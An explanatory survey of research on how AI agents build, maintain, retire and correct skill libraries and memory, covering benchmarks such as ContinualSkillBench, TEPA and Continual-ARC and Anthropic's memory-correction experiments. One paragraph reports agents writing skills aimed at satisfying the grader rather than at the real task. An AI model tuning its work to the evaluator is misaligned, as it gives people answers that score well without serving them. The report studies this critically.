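Similarity scores are an unreliable guide to which skills to merge. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.93 between the descriptions of two skills, reading JSON files and reading JSONL files. A language model that compared what the two skills do rated their equivalence at only 0.30 out of 1. Another pair, reconciling documents and combining evidence from several documents, had a similarity of only 0.59, but the model rated their equivalence at 0.95.

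### What the Library Drift experiment measured

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on short Python problems. They started with the 378 problems in the MBPP+ benchmark, dropped the about 273 that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs, and sampled 100 of the rest. The agent learned from 60 of these and was tested on the other 40. In each of 100 rounds, a router chose one skill or none for each problem, and the model wrote its solution in a single call without running any code. When at least three failures shared a pattern, the system wrote a skill for that pattern.

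The library could hold 50 active skills. If a new skill would exceed this cap, the system removed the skill with the lowest score:

score = (successes − failures) / uses

It also retired any skill with at least 100 uses and a score of −0.10 or less. A skill with exactly 100 uses therefore had to succeed at least 46 times to stay.

The success rate on the test problems rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten rounds. The next table shows the gain from the first ten rounds to the last ten, averaged over three runs, for the full system and eight altered versions.

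| Version | Gain (points) | Test problems given a skill | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +32.8 | 73% | 50 |
| Skills written but never used | +0.2 | 0% | 42 |
| Closest match used without a further check | +7.7 | 98% | 42 |
| No guide to writing skills | +18.7 | 80% | 50 |
| Faster and stricter retirement | −1.9 | 19% | 2 |
| No merging of similar failure patterns | +37.4 | 80% | 50 |
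| No skipping of patterns already covered | +36.3 | 70% | 50 |
| Cap of 100 skills | +31.7 | 75% | 100 |
| Writing guide renewed every ten rounds | +37.2 | 74% | 50 |

The clearest result came from removing the step that rejects unsuitable skills. In the full system, a language model reviewed the closest matches and could reject them all, which it did for about a quarter of the problems. Without that step, the system supplied a skill for nearly every problem, and most of the gain disappeared.

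The evidence that growth does harm is much weaker, because no version let the library grow without limit. Doubling the cap hardly changed the average gain, although gains in the three runs with the doubled cap ranged from 17 to 44 points. Turning off either of two filters against duplicates did no harm, but a third filter stayed on in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that library drift explains why self-written skills didn't help in SkillsBench, but the agents there wrote new skills for each task, so they had no growing library.

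Under the stricter rule, the system retired a skill after 20 uses if it had succeeded in half of them or fewer. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a 1.9-point drop in success that hasty retirement does harm, but that drop is less than one problem out of 40. They attribute the drop to the small number of trials, because a good skill can have an unlucky start. The higher threshold may matter just as much. The model solved fewer than a third of these problems without skills, so a skill that raised its success rate to 45% would usually still be retired.

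The same weakness affects the normal rule, because the score doesn't measure how success with a skill differs from success without it. The system therefore retires a skill that raises success from 20% to 40% on hard problems, which scores −0.20, and keeps one that lowers success from 90% to 60% on easy problems, which scores +0.20. *SpatialCraft* avoids this mistake by pairing attempts with and without each lesson.

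Other studies have varied the size of the library. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time with 16 or 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) measured the effects of wrong choices and longer context separately. Agents made more wrong choices as the library grew, while the longer context had no measurable effect.

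In *Skill-Use* (2026), when agents with 10 to 30 skills failed, it was mostly because they opened none of them. The added skills were random, so they probably seldom resembled the one the task needed. The effects of size and quality are also easy to confuse, since an older library may contain a larger share of faulty skills. *SkillOps* (2026) therefore tested libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, first with the share of degraded skills rising with size and then with it fixed at half.

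### Maintaining skills or just keeping the context

Maintaining a skill library takes work, so it should help an agent more than just keeping earlier tasks and feedback available. Guan and colleagues tested this with five sequences of 100 tasks each, one each in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks in each sequence get harder, and later ones need steps that the agent practised in earlier ones. In the finance sequence, the agent starts by finding how much cash a company held in two different years. In task 35 it has to find a growth rate, and in task 81 it has to write a program that calculates a company's cost of capital. After each task, the agent sees its score with comments and may write or revise skills.

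GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.469 out of 1 on law, finance and healthcare tasks when they started each task afresh. They averaged 0.585 when they kept the earlier context and feedback but wrote no skills, and 0.582 when they also maintained a library. These averages exclude tasks on which any condition produced no valid output. Including those tasks gives 0.569 without a library and 0.568 with one.

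The averages are equal, but the results differ by type of question. On questions with one exact answer, maintaining skills did better in five of the six combinations of model and subject and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, context alone did better in five of the six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent repeat a fixed procedure but can keep it reusing old solutions when a question leaves more freedom.

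Much of what the agents learned may have been how to satisfy the grader. On exact-answer healthcare questions, GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 32% to 86% with context alone, which seems too large a gain to come from new medical knowledge. One of its finance skills covers cases where the judge expects a combined figure. A healthcare skill written by Claude warns that a language model may grade the answer against a list of criteria, which is useful in the benchmark but wouldn't help a patient.

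GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote 384 skills over the 500 tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. A typical GPT-4o skill filters trading data by date, while a typical GPT-5.3-Codex skill applies to many financial tables because it checks the units, the period and whether a question asks for a single item or a subtotal. *SkillFlow* (2026) similarly found that Qwen models added a skill after nearly every task, while stronger models repeatedly revised a few. The models it tested differed mainly in how well they repaired bad skills. Despite GPT-4o's fragmented library, working through the tasks in sequence raised its average score by 0.077, compared with 0.058 for Claude.

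Claude's healthcare skill also lists vaccination advice for six countries. That advice will change, and the skill has no instruction for the agent to check whether it is still current.

### Changed facts: the TEPA experiments

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when the right action changes without notice. The agent chose a tool for each task, and a hidden rule determined which one worked. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks: a stable phase, a slight change, a full reversal and a return. In a second version, the tools had to read real data files. A fixed program made the choices instead of a language model, so differences in score came from the memory rules. The table shows the average success rate during the full reversal over 50 runs.

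| Memory rule | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every entry | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Replace an entry after a new success | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Clear the memory exactly when the rule changes | 0.812 | – |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

When the system kept every entry, the agent continued to choose the old tool, whereas an agent without memory sometimes picked the right one by chance. Replacing old entries didn't help because of the same lock-in problem. The system recorded only successes, and an agent that keeps using the old tool has no success with the new one to record.

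TEPA stores each entry as a key, which identifies its subject, and a value. For the refund agent, the key might be "approval limit" and the value "$100". The system counts the results that support the entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that it still holds:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule is slow to retire an entry with a long record of success. After 40 successes, q would fall below 0.3 only after 95 failures. A second rule therefore uses recent results and retires the entry if fewer than 34% of them, out of at least three, were successes, so two failures out of three are enough.

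Retired entries go into an archive that ordinary searches skip. The system considers a new value only after three results support it, and an archived value can return if later evidence supports it. With retirement switched off, the score during the reversal fell to 0.211.

TEPA did better than clearing the memory at exactly the right moment, so part of its advantage must come from how it found the new tool. It also relies on keys to identify which entries concern the same subject. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of these keys, its score dropped to 0.777.

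These scores don't measure how a language model responds to two conflicting entries. A separate test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer questions about updated facts. TEPA and simple overwriting both got 89.0% right, while a memory that kept everything got 58.3%. Overwriting worked this time because the agent was given the new fact directly and didn't have to discover it. But on very long histories, TEPA got none of the questions right, while keeping everything got 35%. In a test on changed user preferences, a version of TEPA that also tried out new entries did no better overall than having no memory.

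### The upkeep cycle, step by step

Zep AI and Microsoft have each described their own product for maintaining the skills of agents in everyday use. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents Zep Agent Skills. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues) presents Skill Optimization, part of Microsoft's Foundry platform for building agents. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (November 2026) described Foundry's optimizer, which proposes changes to an agent's skills, as still in preview.

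The cycle starts with evidence of whether the agent succeeded or failed. In Microsoft's example, a customer cancels a $33 order after four hours and the agent promises a full refund. The agent's instructions set a $5 fee for cancelling after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. The software logged no error, and only the record of the conversation showed the mistake. Zep stores an agent's reported outcome separately from any confirmation by a tool, a person or another system, and only confirmed successes can support a new skill. Zep checks who sent the confirmation but can't prove that the result is true.

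Next, a language model proposes a change. Microsoft's system requires each lesson to quote the record, and discards quotes it can't find there. It also compares acceptable and unacceptable answers from the same batch, because customers rarely ask exactly the same question twice. In Zep's system, every claim in a skill must cite recorded events, and a second model checks the claims. A failed attempt can support a warning but not a step in the procedure.

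Microsoft's system and Zep differ most in how they check a new skill before admitting it. If the developer has set up an evaluation, Microsoft's system tests the candidate skill against the current agent on records that were not used to learn the skill. It also scans the skill for security problems, and a developer must decide whether to attach it to the agent. Zep runs its own scans but never executes a candidate, and by default it needs no human approval to admit one that passes. Chalef and colleagues chose this so that a skill can help on the next task. Customers can instead require human approval or their own tests.

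Both services save each accepted skill as a fixed version, so a later edit creates a new version. Zep also accepts related changes together or not at all, so a reviewer can't approve a new skill and leave out the conflict that came with it.

Repairs work best when they change little. Zep edits only the parts of a skill for which it has new evidence, and hides a skill from search while a conflict about it is unresolved. It also keeps a list of the skills that cite each record, so if someone deletes a record, it can immediately hide those skills and schedule a repair. Even small repairs can add up to a bad skill. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, with some rules tied to particular cells.

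An owner can also look for outdated skills before they fail. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts a skill's assumptions about outside services and software, then checks them against current conditions. With the best model, the method found 76% of known problems and raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill was still valid. For the refund skill, such a check would compare its $100 limit with the policy page each day.

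For retirement, Zep uses later results. It multiplies each skill's text-match score in search by a weight:

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate successful attempts the skill is based on, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed result, and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k determines how much the original evidence counts. With k = 4, a skill based on one attempt starts with a weight of 0.5. After one success and four failures, its weight falls to 3/9, or 0.33, so it appears lower in the results. A scheduled job can also retire a new skill that agents don't use.

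The last step is rollback. A Microsoft developer can return to the previous version of a skill. In Zep, restoring an old version creates a new one with the same content, which keeps the history complete.

The reported results give little evidence about most of this cycle. In Zep's main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted the tasks, and weaker models then did the same tasks with and without skills drawn from its successes. Skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. In a set of banking tasks, the gain was 17.0 points on tasks where Opus had succeeded every time and 0.6 points on tasks where it had never succeeded. Chalef and colleagues froze the library before these tests, so the tests did not involve the search weights, retirement or rollback.

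One failure did involve upkeep. One version of an AppWorld task asked for songs that a user had liked and downloaded, while another asked for songs that the user had liked or downloaded. Zep's system merged the two versions and kept only one of the rules.

Komma and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2 points on questions the agents hadn't seen. The questions came from Microsoft's internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the training records. Like Zep's result, this figure measures the value of new skills, not of maintaining them over months.

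### Rare skills and stale skills

Retirement is hardest to get right for skills that agents seldom use. Suppose the shop has a skill for refunding customs duty, which comes up twice a year. It saves $30 per use while it is correct and does $200 of damage if the rules have changed. For $5, the agent can check the current rules first, and if the skill is out of date, it works out the procedure afresh. These invented figures give the following average value per use, compared with having no skill:

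| Chance that the skill is out of date | Delete it | Use it unchecked | Check it before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | $25.40 | $24.40 |
| 5% | $0 | $18.50 | $23.50 |
| 20% | $0 | −$16.00 | $19.00 |
| 50% | $0 | −$85.00 | $10.00 |

Once the chance that a skill is outdated exceeds 13%, deleting it is better than using it unchecked. But checking it before use is better than deleting it until that chance reaches 83%. This matters most for rarely used skills, because months pass between uses and things may change in that time.

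An agent can't tell whether a rarely used skill is still good by counting its uses. The customs skill, used twice a year, would take 50 years to reach the 100 uses that Zhang and colleagues require. A rule that deletes rarely used entries, like the one Xiong and colleagues tested for trajectories, would remove it regardless of its quality. The skill also rarely crowds out others, because few requests resemble it. Near-copies of the ordinary refund skill are better candidates for removal, because the agent loses almost nothing without them.

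Zep adds a skill after a single success because some procedures are rarely needed, but its scheduled job can retire those same skills for lack of use. A person can restore them, but agents can't find retired skills through search. An agent handling the next customs refund could use the archived skill only if someone remembered it and restored it, or if the harness searched the archive whenever it found no active skill for a task.

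## Do stored skills save work? The Continual-ARC test

A stored skill can be useful even if the agent would have succeeded without it, because the agent may need less help and make fewer mistakes. Measuring this benefit requires tasks that recur. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds such a test from ARC-AGI-1, a public set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another.

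In one task, the output is a larger grid whose four quarters show the input and its three rotations. A program can generate any number of inputs for this rule, so the task can return with a grid the agent has never seen. An agent that stored the rule can solve the new puzzle at once, but storing only the previous finished grid would not help.

The agent works through 200 puzzles, with eight inputs for each of 25 tasks. A task comes up a few times, is replaced by others, and later returns. The median gap between two visits to a task is five puzzles, and the longest is 141. Each puzzle starts a new conversation, so the agent carries over only what its harness saved. The agent also sees a label for the task, because the same grid can be a valid input for two different rules.

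### What a visit costs

A visit starts with the label and the input grid, but no examples. The agent can request a demonstration, which is another input with its correct output, or submit an answer and learn only whether it is right. Each demonstration costs one point and so does each wrong answer, up to eight of each. A puzzle that the agent fails to solve costs the whole budget of 16 points. With d demonstrations and w wrong answers, a visit uses this share of the budget:

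u = (d + w) / 16 if the agent solves the puzzle, and u = 1 if it doesn't

Suppose that on its first visit to the rotation task, the agent buys two demonstrations and submits a grid of mirror images, which is wrong. It buys a third demonstration, sees its mistake and answers correctly. The visit costs 4 points, or 25% of the budget. The cost of the next visit depends on what the agent kept:

| What the agent kept | What it does on the return | Points |
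|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeats the first visit | 4 |
| The finished grid | Submits it, fails, then repeats the first visit | 5 |
| The rule in words, with advice to confirm it | Buys one demonstration, then answers correctly | 1 |
| A working program for the rule | Runs it on the new grid | 0 |

Memory of a task can't save anything on the first visit to it. The learnable budget is therefore the amount that an agent without memory spends on returns. Write U₀ for the average share of the budget that this agent uses over all 200 puzzles, B for the part of U₀ that comes from returns, and U for the average with memory. The share learned is then

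L = (U₀ − U) / B

For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at high reasoning effort, working without a harness, used 29.1% of the budget, including 26.5 percentage points on returns. Adding a simple cache that showed the model every demonstration it had already obtained for the task reduced its use to 21.7%, so L = (29.1 − 21.7) / 26.5 = 0.28. This cache is a useful minimum because it requires no judgment about what to save.

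The score counts only demonstrations and wrong answers. Lenton and colleagues recorded tokens and computing time but left them out of the score, because any choice of how to weigh them against feedback would have decided the comparison in advance.

### The same agent with its memory wiped

To find U₀ for an agent in a harness, the researchers ran a second copy with the same model, harness and puzzles, and before each puzzle they deleted everything the harness had written. If they had only compared an agent's returns with its first visits, it could have learned something useful and still seemed to get worse. Later inputs can be harder, so even models with no memory used 3 to 16 points more of the budget on returns than on first visits.

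Comparing the agent with the bare model would not have separated the effect of memory from that of the rest of the harness. In a version of the test built on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of levels alone and 65.8% in a harness called prime-agent. The copy with its memory wiped also solved 65.8%, so none of the gain came from memory.

Snorkel AI's *continual learning bench* subtracts the score of a memoryless copy in the same way. ContinualSkillBench added a copy that kept its context but wrote no skills, which separates the value of skills from the value of remembering. A wiped copy can also be a poor reference if the harness makes the model play badly. The small model Qwen3.5-9B did worse in the prime-agent harness than on its own, so Lenton and colleagues report the budgets as well as the savings.

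### What three harnesses kept

Lenton and colleagues tested three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna at low, medium and high reasoning effort: prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw, a popular personal agent. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* describes hermes-agent as an open-source rival from Nous Research that builds skills automatically. Each harness ran with its memory on and no added advice about what to save. Their shares learned ranged from −0.15 to 0.04, and none differed measurably from zero. The cache of demonstrations had shares learned of 0.19 to 0.28.

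In prime-agent, an entry lasts beyond the current session only if the agent marks it as global. This rule is in the harness's prompt, but GPT-6 Luna never marked an entry as global in 600 sessions, so every return began with an empty store. However, a fault in the researchers' set-up stopped several bundled skills from loading, including one that reviews a session and updates the store. The agent could still have saved entries by other means, and repairing the fault made no measurable difference in reruns with two other models.

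With hermes-agent, the model loaded a skill on at least 174 of the 175 returns at every effort level, but the skills mostly contained general advice on approaching puzzles. At low effort, the harness also saved files about particular tasks, and the model received material naming the current task on 46 returns. The agent solved 52% of those puzzles, compared with 81% of the others, perhaps because it had written more about the tasks it found hard. The skills also reduced how often the model ran code, from 8 to 15 times per puzzle for the wiped copy to about two or three.

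In openclaw, a scheduled process is supposed to move useful memories into a file that the agent reads in every session. An entry qualifies only after the agent's own searches have found it several times, and no entry qualified. The logs covered 333 returns to tasks that the agent had already solved, and the earlier correct answer did not reappear on any of them. The set-up was again partly at fault, because the researchers had not configured memory search and 10 of 11 searches at low effort failed. In a shorter test with search working, the process still moved nothing into the file.

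Saving the right rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will see it. GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, running in prime-agent, saved a rule in words to the global store for all 25 tasks. But the harness listed at most six entries at the start of a puzzle, and it selected them before it had any information about which task was coming. The store already held an entry for the task on 154 returns, but the list included one on only 40 of them.

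| Returns | Number | Demonstrations bought | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list included the task's rule | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% |
| The store had the rule but the list didn't | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7% |
| Wiped copy | 175 | 2.29 | 24.7% |

A listed rule saved about 14 points of the budget, or slightly more than two demonstrations or wrong answers per puzzle. This is the saving per use from the earlier break-even calculation, measured in feedback instead of money. The agent got this saving on only about a quarter of the returns where it could have. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) concludes that a harness should keep a small index that points to detailed records, and that its owner should continue testing retrieval as the memory grows.

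### Telling the harness to keep programs

Next, the researchers sent the agent a message after each puzzle, asking it to save anything that might help with the task later. This helped prime-agent, and hermes-agent at medium and high effort, but hardly helped openclaw. At high effort, openclaw's agent wrote 84 notes, 50 of them named for a task. It had not been told to look in them, and it opened the matching note on only one of the 131 returns to a task in its log.

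More specific guidance worked for all three harnesses, which saved between 0.17 and 0.62 of the learnable budget. The agent was told to write a Python program for each task, check it against every demonstration, save it in a folder, and run it first when the task came back. The agent loses no points for running a program, so it can test a rule before risking an answer, much as Wu and colleagues' agent did by replaying its game log.

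Those figures come from comparing the agent with a wiped copy that received the same guidance. Telling an agent to write and check programs can improve its play even if it keeps nothing. For example, prime-agent's wiped copy used 2.4 to 5.0 points less of the budget with the guidance than without it. Comparing the guided agent with an unguided copy would have made that improvement look like an effect of memory.

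A much simpler system did at least as well, with a share learned between 0.49 and 0.62. It had no harness, only a store with one program per task. When a task returned, the system ran the stored program automatically and called the model only if the program failed. The harnesses therefore had the tools they needed, but their standard instructions didn't lead GPT-6 Luna to save what this kind of work required.

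### Known tasks and new ones

After the 200 puzzles, the researchers froze each agent's memory and gave it two tests. One had four new inputs for each of the 25 known tasks, and the other had 100 held-out tasks. The table shows the share of the wiped copy's spending that each system saved with GPT-6 Luna at high effort. A negative number means the system with memory spent more.

| System | Known tasks, new inputs | Held-out tasks |
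|---|---|---|
| prime-agent, as shipped | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| hermes-agent, as shipped | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| openclaw, as shipped | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| prime-agent, with guidance | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| hermes-agent, with guidance | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| openclaw, with guidance | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| One program per task, no harness | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Cached demonstrations | 0.51 | −0.01 |

The guided agents had memorised their tasks well enough to solve new inputs with little work, but this barely helped with new rules. With this many comparisons, a few will look good by chance, so the 0.13 for hermes-agent is weak evidence of an exception. Across all effort levels, none of the 30 results for systems that kept something was reliably better than zero on held-out tasks, and four were reliably worse. With GLM-5.3 Flash, prime-agent as shipped made a small saving of 0.08, which became clear only after the researchers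 had run the test many times.

In principle, the stored programs could have helped more. The generators build all 400 rules in the ARC-AGI-1 training set from one library of 160 small functions, for operations such as filling cells and shifting objects, and the held-out tasks use similar operations. The researchers therefore told GLM-5.3 Flash to store reusable parts of this kind. It saved 75 functions, but only one served two programs, and 21 of its 25 task programs just called a function containing the whole solution.

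The model then received 131 of the original functions. It used them on fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and saved no work on held-out tasks. So poor choices about what to store don't fully explain the lack of transfer, since this model made little use of good functions even when it had them.

The scoring also leaves little for memory to save on a new task. With guidance and no memory, GLM-5.3 Flash used an average of 2.60 points per held-out puzzle, 1.86 of them on demonstrations. A better solver might need fewer demonstrations, but no stored function can show the agent a rule it hasn't seen before.

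### Training a small model instead

Lenton and colleagues also changed the weights of Qwen3.5-9B by training it to imitate a teacher model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The small model played the puzzles, and at each step the teacher gave the reply it would have made in that situation. The trained model saved 0.57 of the wiped copy's spending on known tasks and 0.29 on held-out ones.

When two users shared one learner, each bringing 25 tasks of their own, the saving on held-out tasks rose to 0.40. Lorica reports that the share of held-out puzzles solved went from about 18% to 62%. With four users the saving was 0.39, but retraining the model from scratch on all their games raised it to 0.46, so the extra tasks did contain more to learn.

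Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen often failed to write an action the harness could parse, and it solved 18 of the 100 held-out puzzles in prime-agent, compared with 31 without a harness. After training with one user, it solved 47 to 52. Untrained Qwen solved 22 to 33 in the harness when given the playing rules its teacher had been given, so training also taught it something about the puzzles themselves.

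The teacher was a stronger model, so the fairest comparison is with written memory from the same teacher. GLM-5.3 Flash played the stream and left Qwen a program for every task and guidance on using the programs. In the last 50 games, Qwen opened a program for its task in 30. The program gave the right grid in 27 of those games, but Qwen solved only 17. With all 71 of the teacher's files in the prompt, Qwen saved 0.64 on known tasks, about as much as it did after training. On held-out tasks it saved 0.02, which is within the range expected by chance.

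Text and training therefore worked about equally well for memorising tasks, but only training transferred clearly to new ones. But the two methods carried different information. The files contained about 89,000 tokens, while the training data contained 21.3 million tokens of the teacher's replies and reasoning. Training also cost about $1,250 for one user, which isn't included in the score. Two other methods of training Qwen, including one in which it learned only from its own wins, did not work reliably. The result is stronger evidence for learning from a capable teacher than for changing weights in general.

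### From grid puzzles to ordinary work

The puzzles show that an agent can work out the same rule again and again, even with a memory system running. They also isolate the reason, because the rules never change and each answer is exactly right or wrong. The pattern largely held on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where Kimi K3.1 Pro learned nothing measurable with prime-agent as shipped and 0.66 of the learnable budget with the guidance. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though none of the three tested here. The researchers have released their code and records for others to check.

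Ordinary work differs from these puzzles in ways that could make memory more or less useful. Each puzzle has a label identifying the returning task, while the refund agent has to recognise that a complaint about a broken lamp calls for the refund skill. A refund program also fails when the shop changes its rules, whereas a program for a grid stays correct. On the other hand, the three harnesses are designed to keep lessons that apply across different kinds of work. Grid puzzles have no equivalent of a user's preferences or the location of a policy page, which might help with many office tasks.

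*PAST-Bench* tests personal agents on tasks closer to the intended use of these harnesses. It runs 204 episodes in 26 scenarios, with and without the agents' retained experience. Across seven models and four harnesses, retained experience improved later results, but unevenly. The three harnesses' failure on puzzles therefore doesn't show that their memory is ineffective in general.

Lorica also recommends comparing everyday agents with copies whose memory has been wiped, tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. The shop could give the refund agent and its wiped copy the same requests and count rejected forms, policy searches and calls to a manager. In Continual-ARC, a wrong shortcut fails as soon as the agent submits the grid. But a wrong shortcut like splitting large refunds would lower all three counts, so the shop would also have to check each refund against its policy.

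## Correcting memory between sessions: Anthropic's experiments with Claude

If an agent misreads something during a session and writes the mistake down, it will probably read the note in later sessions and trust it. In *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, Anthropic describes a way to catch such mistakes. When the agent is idle, a model rereads the records of old sessions and corrects the notes, a process that Anthropic calls dreaming.

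Anthropic tested its own Claude models and also sells a memory service for agents. Its evidence ranges from comparisons of the same model with and without memory to anecdotes about a single run.

### Logs, notes, wikis and preloaded text

The article distinguishes four layers of memory, which 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, lays out in a table. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

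| Layer | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs | The full record of requests, actions and observations | Monday's rejected form, the policy page and the second attempt |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent chose to keep | "Refunds above $100 need an approval code" |
| Wiki | Pages on particular topics, linked to one another and to notes | A page on refunds with links to gift cards and customs duty |
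| Preloaded text | A short text that the harness adds to every new session | "Read the refund page before filing a form" |

The agent has to search for or open anything in the first three layers. It always sees the preloaded text, so it doesn't need to know there is something to look for. But that text uses up context in every session, and any mistake in it reaches every session. The model also follows long instruction files less reliably, according to the Claude Code documentation cited by 机器之心. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, which serves as an index to the rest.

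Dreaming works across all four layers. According to 杨 (2026, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*), a model can use it to correct notes, build wiki pages, choose what to preload, organise memory around a goal, and fill gaps left by earlier sessions. In Anthropic's product, a dream takes an existing memory store and one to 100 past sessions, and writes a separate new store. The old store stays unchanged, so an owner can go back to it if the new one turns out worse, according to the newsletter kenhuangus.

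The idea of using idle time this way is older. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models think about a text before anyone asked about it, guessing what users might ask and working out useful results in advance. According to the abstract, this cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5 when there were several related questions about the same text, and it worked best when the questions were easy to predict. Several of the researchers worked at Letta, a company that builds agents with memory. Letta (2025) already suggested in its announcement that agents could reflect on their memories while the user was away.

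### What two models wrote down in Pokémon Red

In the game Pokémon Red, the player explores a map, catches creatures and earns badges by winning important battles. Anthropic gave each model a memory folder it could read and edit, and compared two of the folders after about 10,000 steps. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) gives their sizes.

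| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Characters of text | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Some reports list nine files for Fable 5 because they leave out global.md, which sits above the two folders containing the other nine.

Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These files kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more effort managing them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

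Fable 5 wrote down only information that would not reappear on screen. It kept no notes on the player's money and position because the game displays them on every turn. Its global.md file held the current goal, plans for coming battles and its own rules for using the memory. The other files covered routes and the workings of the game. Based on this example, Lorica advises storing what is hard to rediscover.

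Even this tidy memory contained a doubtful rule. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and caught it on the next try. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures in a row. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so that try might have worked without the change.

The comparison can't show how much the notes contributed to the badges, because Fable 5 is a much newer model and would probably have played better with any notes, or with none. Giving each model the other's folder, or wiping the folders as Lenton and colleagues did in Continual-ARC, would have separated the effect of the notes from that of the model. Claude Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes and finished the game, but it too is far stronger than Sonnet 3.7.

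### The wrong side of Mt. Moon

One run shows how a single wrong note can mislead an agent for a long time. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and exit in the east. The player can jump down a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up, and jumping down puts them back on the road they came by.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where the player's team can heal, as its landmark. The building is on the western side, before the cave, but Claude wrote down that it was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it therefore announced that it had passed Mt. Moon and marked the crossing as done in its notes. A few steps later it dropped off the ledge.

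The fall should have made Claude doubt the note. But its navigation tool didn't show the ledge, so Claude decided it had been on the correct side all along and had just walked too far west. 机器之心 reports that it ended up back on the earlier road three times. After the third time, Claude wrote that it should stop instead of going in circles. It got an automatic reply telling it to continue, and went back to the previous city for supplies. It never reached Cerulean City in that run.

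Anthropic then ran a dream on the memory folder containing the mistake. Claude compared its notes with the session log, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and passed through it to Cerulean City.

This is better evidence than the comparison of Sonnet 3.7 with Fable 5, because the main difference between the two attempts was the correction. It is still a single pair of runs. Anthropic also chose a folder it knew contained an error, so the test can't show how often dreaming finds mistakes that nobody has noticed, or how often it introduces an error into a correct note.

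The log helped because it recorded what had happened in the game. But it also recorded Claude's statement that it had already passed Mt. Moon, so a reviewer that treated such statements as evidence would have confirmed the note. Errors can return from trajectories in the same way after someone deletes a rule. A model that rereads a log therefore has to separate what the agent observed from what it concluded.

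### Learning from database questions

Anthropic's clearest measurements come from the database task in Snorkel AI's continual learning benchmark. The agent queries a database to answer a series of questions, each in a new session, and only its memory folder carries over. After answering, it sees the correct answer and can write a note. To learn from a mistake, it has to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and save the result as a rule.

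Older models completed only some of these steps. Sonnet 4.6 guessed at causes but left its guesses untested and scattered across files. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed and wrote corrections when it was wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete all the steps, and most of its entries included a rule, the reason to believe it, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls.

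박 gives the average rewards for three of the newer models:

| Model | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

All three models reached nearly the same score with memory. The two newest gained less because they already answered more questions correctly without it. The benefit of memory doesn't simply grow with model strength, because weak models take poor notes and strong ones may have less left to learn.

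These comparisons are fair because they test the same model with and without memory. But the agent received the correct answer after every question, which many real tasks never provide. Without correct answers, ACE lost almost all of its gain on labelling financial reports. Comparing written notes with no memory also can't show that notes are the best way to use past sessions. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, summarising the paper behind the benchmark, reports that keeping earlier work in the context beat dedicated memory systems.

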